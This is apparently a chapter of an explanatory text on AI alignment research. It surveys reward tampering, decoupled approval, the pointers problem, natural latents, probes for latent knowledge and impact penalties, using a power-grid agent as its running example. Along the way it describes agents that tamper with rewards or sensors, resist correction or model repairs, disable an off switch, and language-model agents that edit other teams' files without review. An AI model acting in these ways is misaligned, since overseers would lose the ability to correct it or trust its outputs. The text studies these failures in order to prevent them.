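Hibbard's main example is a small world with three hidden on–off variables, which step through a fixed cycle except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees with values of its own choosing. If it uses the box, it misses the random flips. After 100 steps there is only about a 37% chance that no flip has occurred, so its guesses get worse and it expects fewer points. The agent therefore doesn't use the box. Without random flips, an agent that had learned the cycle would gain nothing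 from either continuing to look or using the box.

Hibbard demonstrates this with an example and offers no proof for a broad class of agents. A drawback of the approach is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must start as a description that the agent later matches to something in the model. In the example, the description is "the variable that is not observed", which matches exactly one thing. For an instruction such as keeping John Smith healthy, the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in a model that nobody designed. It may find no match and either fail or keep looking, or it may match the description to the wrong thing and pursue that instead.

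### Judging plans by the current objective

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The distinction matters because the two have different remedies. A system tampers with the function if it rewrites the scoring program, and with an input if it alters the sensor or exploits a GPS bug that makes a self-driving car appear to have arrived.

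To prevent tampering with the reward function, the agent can judge every future plan by the function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the program that computes its reward, because the current program would still assign a reward of 0.2 to a sensor reading of 0.2. It can still gain by altering the sensor to read 1.0, because the current program would assign that reading a reward of 1.0.

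Judging plans by the current objective can also make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user standing on one square will correct the mistake if the agent passes by, and other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both.

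An agent that judges by its current objective behaves differently depending on how it predicts its own later choices. If it predicts that a corrected objective would change those choices, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though it would always choose by its current objective, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the reward squares, so it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

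Suppose engineers will correct the power grid agent's objective on Friday. Judged by its current objective, the agent's actions over the rest of the year are worth 100 points without the correction and 60 with it. Blocking the correction takes away 5 points, leaving 95. An agent that foresees how the correction will change its later choices compares 95 with 60 and blocks it. An agent that ignores this change compares 95 with 100 and lets the engineers work, but this second agent also won't protect its objective from accidents.

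An agent can instead treat the objective as a fact about people that it has yet to learn, as in the assistance games described earlier. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. Its only reason to influence what people tell it is to make their feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that the agent might interrogate someone by force. As in assistance games, a wrong model of people can mislead the agent, and it can't correct that model from data alone because it never observes their wishes. In another design, the agent pursues the objective people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Its actual actions can't change that objective, but it may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy.

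Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's proposal to prevent tampering with inputs, computing the reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that remembers altering the sensor still believes the line is unreliable. The agent could try to alter its beliefs instead, so it has to judge plans by its current predictive model as well as its current objective.

The post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* points out that, as a side effect, this arrangement can lead an agent to resist repairs to its model, because it judges a repair, like any other plan, by the model it has now. If the grid agent's model rules out failures in hot lines, an update that includes them will make the agent run the lines cooler and accept more outages. Under the old model, the extra outages bring no benefit, so an agent that foresees the change in its behaviour may refuse the update. This incentive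 also disappears if the agent ignores changes in its later choices when it evaluates the update.

Everitt and colleagues show only that, under stated assumptions, the agent has no reason to tamper. One assumption is that the objective affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the objective, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The analysis also assumes that the objective is good, so an agent that never tampers can still competently pursue the wrong thing.

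### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Many systems learn their objective from human approval, which arrives through a channel the agent may be able to influence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. If the action it carries out corrupts the channel, the inflated rating goes to whichever action it asked about.

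Suppose the supervisor would honestly rate repairing the line at 0.9 and altering the approval channel at 0.2. Altering the channel adds 0.8 to any rating sent through it. An ordinary learner that tries both actions receives 0.9 for repairs and 1.0 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that still chooses between the two at random receives an average of 1.3 for repairs and 0.6 for tampering. Both averages include the same 0.4 bonus, so the gap between them is still 0.7 and the agent learns to repair the line.

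The proof follows the same reasoning. The expected update contains the true approval plus a corruption term, which averages out to zero because the corruption is independent of the question. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering, so the guarantee doesn't weaken when the agent discovers a trick nobody anticipated.

It weakens if the trick affects some ratings more than others. Suppose tampering adds 2 points, but only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, tampering now gets an average rating of 1.2, which is higher than the average for repairs. In this example, an agent that tampers less than 35% of the time learns to stop, while one that tampers more often learns to tamper even more. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption fall outside their assumption.

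They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, with neural networks choosing the actions. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed well on the task. Without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, one version of the method converged on tampering. The experiments support separating the action an agent takes from the action it asks about. Because the approval came from a synthetic signal that accounted for long-term consequences, the experiments don't show that engineers could judge a new threshold's effects ten years ahead. A later section discusses reviewers who see only part of the outcome.

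### Objectives in terms of someone else's concepts

An objective defined over modelled states has to specify which states it refers to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this is harder than it looks, because people mostly value latent variables in their own models of the world. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers and never observes directly. For example, people want others to be happy and not just to look happy, but they can only infer happiness from signs such as a smile, which may be insincere.

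Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and learns from how the person ranks them. The person ranks worlds lower when the pictures include news of mass graves, but misses killings that nobody reported. The AI may conclude that people want atrocities kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could foresee the effects of those actions. People's behaviour doesn't fully reveal what they value either, since someone can care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

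Some latent variables refer to nothing real. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but no state of the world corresponds to that wish. An AI that plans with the person's model will repeat the person's mistakes in its predictions, but the AI's own, better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about. For example, an engineer might want every line to be "in good order", while the AI's model contains the temperature and tension of each metre of cable but no variable for good order.

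A system that keeps learning may stop using the concepts that define its objective. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an agent learns classical physics, receives a goal about how atoms move, and then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model represents as existing.

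De Blanc proposes translating the old goal by comparing how the agent's old and new models of the world behave. In one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at either end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The method searches for a mapping in each direction so that each model can predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. The best mapping in ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end. If its goal had been the second position from the left, the translation would have given full value to the new second position and about half to the middle one.

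This method is sensible, but de Blanc describes it as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It can also preserve the wrong feature. Suppose the grid agent's old model has only working and tripped lines, and the new one adds overheating lines. An overheating line still carries power, so on the evidence available to the old model it behaves like a working one. A translation based on that behaviour could give it full value, even though the engineers would have objected if asked.

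### Concepts that survive translation

Wentworth's own response to the pointers problem is to look for concepts that any good model of the same world must contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set out two conditions for a latent variable Λ that connects two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

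A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a settled gas in a container is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature of the whole, and once someone knows it, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in a distant chunk. The frequency of an alternating-current grid is a similar example. Instruments at two distant substations show nearly the same frequency, and the other small fluctuations they measure are mostly local.

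The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Both sets of variables must satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Redundancy is enough because each part of the world determines Alice's variable on its own, which makes that variable information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's variables account for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so they must contain Alice's variable. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could take X₁ itself as his latent variable. That choice trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's guarantee holds only if X₁ alone determines her variable. The same argument applies to X₂.

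Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. If ε_med and ε_red are the errors in mediation and redundancy, measured in bits, then the uncertainty left in Alice's variable once Bob's is known is at most

ε_med + 2 × ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can therefore work out Carol's result with no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, out of a maximum of one bit.

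For the grid, the theorem suggests writing the objective in terms of quantities that can be inferred from each of several separate sources. A line's temperature might qualify if a thermal camera and the sag of the cable each reveal it. But the theorem establishes only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it, and it may be very complicated. Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent. In the exact case, one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common value and are independent once that value is known.

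The programme is small and unfinished. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the wider topic. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth reports that natural latents were the main focus in 2023 and 2024, but attention has since shifted to finding the next piece of theory. The existing mathematics can pick out which variables should appear in a high-level description, but it gives little help with how to represent them or what laws connect them. How neural networks represent such structure is even less settled.

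It is also unclear whether the theory covers the concepts people care about most. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, observes that the published examples are mostly gases, dogs, trees and coins, and very rarely friendship or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness. A reader of Wentworth's update objects that love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different kind of mind might not find them natural. Until someone works through the harder cases, natural latents offer more help with line temperatures than with a fair distribution of outages.

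### Whether language models already have the concepts

The best argument against this worry is that capable language models already understand what people mean. The pointers problem is most alarming for an AI whose concepts are alien, but language models learn from human writing and have to predict how people use words such as "safe" and "fair". As described earlier, Gemini can predict that the owner of a house of cards would like a cleaning robot to spare it. A designer could state the objective in plain language and let the model interpret it. Even if a future system's physics did not include the concept of good order, the system could still predict which lines an engineer would say are in good order.

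Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence for this view. They note that children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already share most of the relevant concepts with adults. Neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret, and different networks seem to converge on similar representations. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a large degree of convergence appears to be the default in practice, though they think it isn't guaranteed.

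This is a strong reply to the claim that an AI would lack the concepts, at least for everyday goods. But an AI can have a concept without aiming at it. Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks on the grid, and the agent has a chance to alter the sensor in 10 of them. An agent that aims at reliability repairs the line every time and scores 0.9 on each task, for a total of 900. An agent that aims at the reading scores 0.9 on the 990 ordinary tasks and 1.0 on the other 10, for a total of 901. Both understand reliability, but training on the reading slightly favours the agent that doesn't aim at reliability. If the designers remove the 10 tasks, both agents score 891 on the rest, so the score doesn't favour either.

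The way a network first learns to represent its goal might still favour reliability, and plain-language instructions probably help. But these are hopes about how training generalises, and they matter most in conditions where no engineer is available to confirm what the words should mean, such as loads the grid has never carried.

If the concept is already inside the network, a designer could try to find it and connect it to the objective directly. This is the eventual aim of *The Plan*. Recent work suggests that finding the concept is the easier part. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that break a network's internal activity into features, using concepts the researchers already knew. Although each feature typically responded to only one concept, each concept was spread over many features. Adjusting a single feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings.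 A designer who turned up a feature for reliability might therefore also change how the agent treats cost or safety.

### Getting the model to report what it knows

A more modest use of the agent's knowledge is to ask it whether its objective still tracks the real goods it stands for. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't check the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of reporter, a distinction from 2021 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence available to them.

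Suppose engineers label 10,000 cases for training, and in 100 of them someone has altered the sensor without the engineers knowing, so they label the lines in those cases as sound. The human simulator agrees with every label, while the direct translator correctly reports the faults and is marked wrong on 100 cases. Training on these labels therefore pushes the model towards telling engineers what they already believe. If a crew inspects those 100 lines by hand and corrects the labels, the translator scores 100% and the original simulator 99%. But a model that simulates an engineer with access to the crew's report would also score 100%, and would still be wrong about faults that the crew can't see.

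*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model under oversight ranging from weak to strong and tells the model which level applies. In deployment, it asks the model for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve of. The approach depends on the model extending the pattern beyond the best oversight it encountered in training, which is more plausible if the model has already learned what better oversight would reveal.

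Other researchers read the model's internal activity instead of relying on its answer. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict, for instance, whether a statement is true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier experiments on "quirky" language models in which probes recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. The paper's own method trains a second persona inside the model to report on what the model represents, on the theory that a model has better access to its own states than an outside decoder does.

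Those early successes may not be typical. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) points to two circumstances, when the model's answers are badly calibrated and when its behaviour conceals what it knows. If probes seldom add anything, that is partly good news, since it would mean that models usually say what they know. An agent that has altered a sensor is the exception that matters here, because it has something to conceal.

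Turning a successful probe into the objective would bring back the original problem. The probe's output is another reading, and training an agent to raise it rewards any internal state that the probe misinterprets as good, even if the line doesn't improve. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about rewards based on beliefs, which work only if the reward function interprets those beliefs accurately. It is safer to use the probe as a check and keep its output out of the training objective.

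A utility could test whether its probe detects the condition of the lines or only the sensor readings by making the two disagree. It could set the sensors on 50 faulty lines to show good readings and the sensors on 50 sound lines to show bad ones, using an isolated section of the grid where a crew has inspected every line. The agent would need other evidence of each line's condition, such as its sag and temperature. A probe that had learned to follow the readings would get all 100 lines wrong, even if it had been right about every line on the working grid.

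## Penalising side effects

Even an objective that refers to the power lines rather than their sensors will leave out goods that nobody thought to include. An impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score for the changes it makes, can protect some of these goods without naming them. It gives the agent a reason to choose the less disruptive of two plans that do the task about equally well.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Designers don't have to list vases as things to protect, because breaking one rules out every later task that involves it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) applies similar reasoning to correction. Designers can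 fix a faulty objective, but the fix comes too late if the agent has already wrecked a factory's equipment. The right objective probably needs working equipment, as many other objectives do, so an agent that stays able to pursue many objectives is likely to stay able to pursue the right one. This approach doesn't require anyone to know which features the proxy omits, unlike holding those features constant while people revise the proxy.

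Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

(reward for the task) − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight β. The penalty discourages side effects without forbidding them. With a suitable weight, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs it requires, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

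### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started work, but other things change the world too. In one of the 2018 test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. Researchers call this interference. On the power grid, such an agent might try to stop engineers from dismantling an old line.

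Another baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to step in. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. Suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An agent that had restored power to a hospital could reduce its penalty by cutting the power again.

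The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for saving the vase, at the same time as the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

This baseline handles delayed effects badly. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent receives no penalty. The usual remedy is for the agent to simulate two futures and compare them several steps ahead. In one it takes the action and then does nothing, and in the other it does nothing from the start.

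Even that can fail. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The baseline of never having acted does give it a reason, which is why Krakovna and colleagues recommend that baseline. But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both restore what would have happened without the agent. Neither baseline encourages the first without also tending to encourage the second. To tell them apart, the agent has to know which of its effects the task was meant to achieve.

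A designer also has to define "doing nothing". For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a grid agent balances supply and demand every minute and an hour of inaction would black out the region, any smaller harm goes unpenalised. A better baseline would be to leave the grid to its existing automatic controls. Krakovna and colleagues note that such baselines are hard to define in a way that works for every task.

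### Measuring what an action takes away

An early measure was based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. It gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty, whether the action breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break something has no reason to limit the damage.

Relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper, accounts for how much the agent has reduced its ability to reach other states. The reachability of a state is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is slightly below 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. With γ at 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90. If an action leaves that state 20 steps away, the loss is about 0.09, and if it makes the state unreachable, the loss is 0.90.

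The future-task method, from the 2020 paper, rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible later tasks, each of which is to reach some state. For each task the agent earns γ^N, where N is the larger of the number of steps needed from its current state and the number needed from the baseline state. The agent therefore gets no credit for making a task easier than it would have been by default. It also earns nothing for a task that would have been impossible by default, such as one involving sushi that someone would have eaten, even if it keeps the task possible. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, this reward gives the agent no reason to interfere. There, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

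Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that the agent measures itself against but doesn't pursue. The agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered and ∅ is doing nothing. R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total auxiliary reward of kind i that the agent could expect if it took action a now and then did its best to earn that reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. The first sum therefore measures how much the action changes what the agent could achieve. The second sum, called the scale, is what it could achieve after doing nothing. Because the first sum is divided by the scale, doubling every auxiliary reward does not change the penalty. λ sets the weight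 of the penalty.

Suppose the grid agent has two auxiliary rewards, one for carrying the full load of a heatwave and one for restarting the grid quickly after a storm. If it does nothing now, it could later earn 10 of each, so the scale is 20. Repairing a line earns 0.6 on the task and leaves the auxiliary values at 9.5 and 10, because the work uses up some spare parts. Loosening the thresholds earns 0.9 but leaves the auxiliary values at 4 and 9, because the lines lose their safety margin.

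| Action | Task reward | Total change in auxiliary values | Change divided by scale | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the line | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.588 | 0.575 |
| Loosen the thresholds | 0.9 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.725 | 0.550 |

The two scores are equal when 0.6 − 0.025λ = 0.9 − 0.35λ, which gives a λ of about 0.92. Above that value, the agent repairs the line, although blackouts are not part of the task or the auxiliary rewards.

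AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, even though people rarely mind if an agent becomes more capable of doing what they want. If it penalised only losses, an agent could disable its off switch without penalty. An agent that has been shut down can't receive auxiliary reward, so disabling the switch increases its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing.

### Setting the weight

The agent loosens the thresholds if λ is too low and does nothing if λ is too high. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent does something useful. Krakovna and colleagues similarly use the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task. In the grid example, the agent does nothing while λ is above 24. Just below 24 it starts repairing lines, and the designer can stop lowering λ there, well above the level at which loosening the thresholds becomes attractive.

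However, the useful range depends on the rewards. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, points out that a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. At a λ of 1, the grid agent would loosen the thresholds if doing so earned more than 0.925. Balogh proves that if an agent's own values always lie between −M and M, a fixed penalty on forbidden actions is enough when it exceeds 2M, because the worst permitted action is then still better than the best forbidden one. A utility could likewise cap the task reward at 1. Any λ above about 1.23 would then make the agent prefer the repair, however many outages the looser thresholds prevented.

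Balogh prefers a veto, which removes harmful actions from the agent's options regardless of their reward. But a veto requires someone to define harm in advance, and an impact penalty is meant for harms that nobody has defined.

### Results in small worlds

Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and took place in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues used five, each of which let the agent cause one kind of trouble: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. They gave AUP 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. With a perfect model and nine steps of lookahead, AUP got the best outcome in all five worlds.

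An ordinary agent failed the first three tests. Relative reachability, with a baseline of never having acted, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues also changed AUP one part at a time. It failed the off-switch and pallet tests when its baseline was the starting state, the vase test when its baseline was never having acted, and the off-switch test when it penalised only losses.

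As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage side effects. If different goals had little in common, the designers would have needed a huge number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't break things". Many goals apparently depend on the same options, at least in small worlds.

The future-task method also did well in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An ordinary agent caused an average of three side effects per game by pushing boxes in ways it couldn't undo. An agent with a reward for reversibility did no better, because collecting a coin was already irreversible. A neural-network version of the future-task method reduced the average to about one. In the sushi world, this version interfered in 64% of games without a baseline and 5% with one.

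*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a board lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain patterns. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns, which don't affect its reward. A small disturbance can spread across the board.

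In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave AUP a single auxiliary reward. During 100,000 steps of random exploration, a neural network learned to compress the board to one number, which became the reward. AUP caused 28% of the side effects that PPO caused without a penalty on the easiest task, about 75% and 63% on two others, and 39% on the task where new cells appeared at random. It also earned 111% of PPO's reward on that last task, but earned less than PPO on one of the others.

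A simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where little changed by itself. On the task with random new cells, it usually left the agent wandering about without earning anything, as one would expect when a penalty compares a changing world with its starting state.

These results are encouraging but limited. The agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in, and a λ well above 0.5 made them stop moving. AUP also doesn't prevent damaging mistakes during training, because the agent first has to learn what its actions do.

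### Penalties for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model works with text and tools, and nobody can calculate exactly how well it could pursue 30 other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

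U(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from evaluator i and a₀ is a safe default action. The evaluators don't have to agree on what the agent should do. It is enough that their scores change when an action departs from the default.

Their method also adjusts λ after every step:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss measures how badly the step went, from 0 to 1, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 10% and η at 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when about one step in ten goes wrong. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In this example, if λ starts at 0 and the agent always chooses the default when λ is 1 or more, the average loss is at most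 21% over the first 100 steps and 11.1% over the first 1,000.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that offer chances to lie, steal and hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options, each for a different ethical concern. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
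|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths without clearly reducing reward, but the strictest lowered reward most of the way to the level of always playing safe. The experiment provides less evidence about goods that nobody has listed, because the method had a usable definition of harm from the start. A language model counted the violations in each option, and its counts determined both the safe default and the loss.

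Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. On the grid, with a target of 1% and η at 0.1, λ would fall by 0.001 after every uneventful decision. If λ started at 1, then after 77 such decisions the agent would prefer to loosen the thresholds. The lines might take years to fail, and λ would keep falling in the meantime.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty on agents that help each other. Two language-model agents worked on separate tasks in the same software repository, and each could edit only its own files. One agent needed a change to a file the other owned, and the rules required such changes to go through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, the owner often made the change anyway, as a favour. In 200 of these tasks, the most obvious change would break an absent team's service,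 although a safe alternative existed.

The agents earned 10 points for every test they passed. Under the penalty, they also lost 10 points whenever one of the absent team's tests failed. The share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of tasks on which the agents did favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The success rate of the agents that needed help fell by the same amount.

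Under the penalty, harmful favours fell from 68 to 34, while safe ones rose from 87 to 107. So the penalty mostly led the agents to help more carefully. Without it, one owner raised a page-size limit for every service. With it, the owner added a separate limit for the one service that needed it. But some harmless help was also lost. Another owner had safely extended how long a single service kept its logs, and under the penalty it approved the same change but never made it.

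Telling the agents which of their earlier changes had broken something worked about as well as the penalty, without the loss of cooperation. The harmful share fell to 20.7%, and the agents did favours on 87% of tasks. The penalty came with a running record of the points lost, so some of its effect may have come from that information rather than from losing points. Like the MACHIAVELLI experiment, this one penalised a harm that someone had already written a test for. Neither experiment shows that a general impact penalty would protect unlisted goods from a language-model agent.

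### Harms the penalty misses

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions can be harmful even if each action is harmless. In principle, AUP can deal with this. If nothing else is changing, the penalties for the separate steps add up to at least the penalty for the whole change. But the agent has to estimate its auxiliary values, and errors in the estimates can hide small changes. Suppose it loosens the thresholds in 100 steps, each of which changes the auxiliary values by 0.07 and earns a reward of 0.009. If its estimates can't detect changes smaller than 0.1, it gets the full reward of 0.9 with no penalty. A monthly comparison with the grid as it would have been without the agent could reveal the total change of 7.

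Osogami also objects that impact measures need to observe the state of the environment, which restricts them to simple settings such as gridworlds. Exact relative reachability also scales badly because it compares every pair of states. A grid with only 20 switches has about a million states and a trillion pairs. AUP needs far fewer calculations. Overman and Bayati's evaluators can work from a written description of an action, which makes their method practical for language-model agents, but it can't penalise an effect that changes none of the evaluators' scores.

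Impact penalties also do little to prevent harm from omission. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, and Krakovna and colleagues deliberately exclude bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, using a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In their simplest version, an agent without a penalty smashed the vat because it was in the way, accidentally rescuing the trapped person 98.7% of the time. An agent with a penalty similar to AUP left the vat intact 99.7% of the time and rescued the person 0.3% of the time.

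Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving what the other person could achieve, which the agent estimated from its own experience of the same world. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still left the vat alone when nobody was inside. This worked because the designers had put other people's welfare into the objective, which the penalty alone could not do.

Penalising gains in ability can give an agent more reason to let harm happen. Suppose a blackout is imminent and would reduce the grid agent's auxiliary values to 1 and 1, while a repair would keep them at 10 and 10. Compared with doing nothing, the repair changes the values by a total of 18, which is divided by a scale of 2 to give a penalty of 9. At a λ of 1, the repair scores 0.6 − 9 = −8.4, so the agent lets the blackout happen. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise the repair, but nor would it discourage the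 agent from disabling its off switch, so the designer would have to protect the switch in some other way.

Finally, the penalty depends on the same world model as the rest of the plan. If the model predicts that hot lines never fail, looser thresholds seem to leave the auxiliary values at 10 and 10, so the penalty is zero and the agent loosens the thresholds at any λ. A designer can calculate the penalty in several models and use the highest result. This helps if at least one model includes the cascade. Measurement gaps cause a similar problem, because if the auxiliary rewards depend on sensor readings that the agent can alter, it can always earn them, whatever condition the lines are in. An impact penalty therefore helps mainly with objective gaps.

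### When a large change would be good

Some of the best actions an agent could take would change a great deal. Suppose that rebuilding an ageing network would double both of the grid agent's auxiliary values, from 10 to 20. The total change is 20 and the scale is 20, so the penalty is λ. With the task reward capped at 1 and λ at 1.23, the rebuild scores at most −0.23, so the agent never chooses it. The settings that reliably prevent the agent from loosening the thresholds also rule out the rebuild.

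Raising the reward for the rebuild would solve this, but only if the designer is sure that no harmful plan could earn the same reward. It would be safer for people to decide on the project themselves and then make the planned new network the baseline. The penalty would no longer apply to the changes they had approved, but it would still apply if the agent flooded a valley or cut off a village during the rebuild.

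## Limiting how strongly the objective is pursued

An impact penalty changes the objective. A designer can also leave the proxy as it is and have the agent pursue it less strongly. This can work if the proxy is reasonably accurate for ordinary actions and misleading only at the extremes.

Suppose that when a power line keeps tripping, a utility's engineers leave it alone 50% of the time, repair it 49.9% of the time and loosen its trip threshold 0.1% of the time. This behaviour is the trusted policy, also called the base or reference policy. A repair prevents 6 outages and has a value of 6. Loosening the threshold prevents 10 outages but has a value of −100 because it risks a blackout. An agent that maximises the number of outages prevented always loosens the threshold. An agent that copies the engineers achieves an average value of 2.9, and one that always repairs the line would achieve 6.

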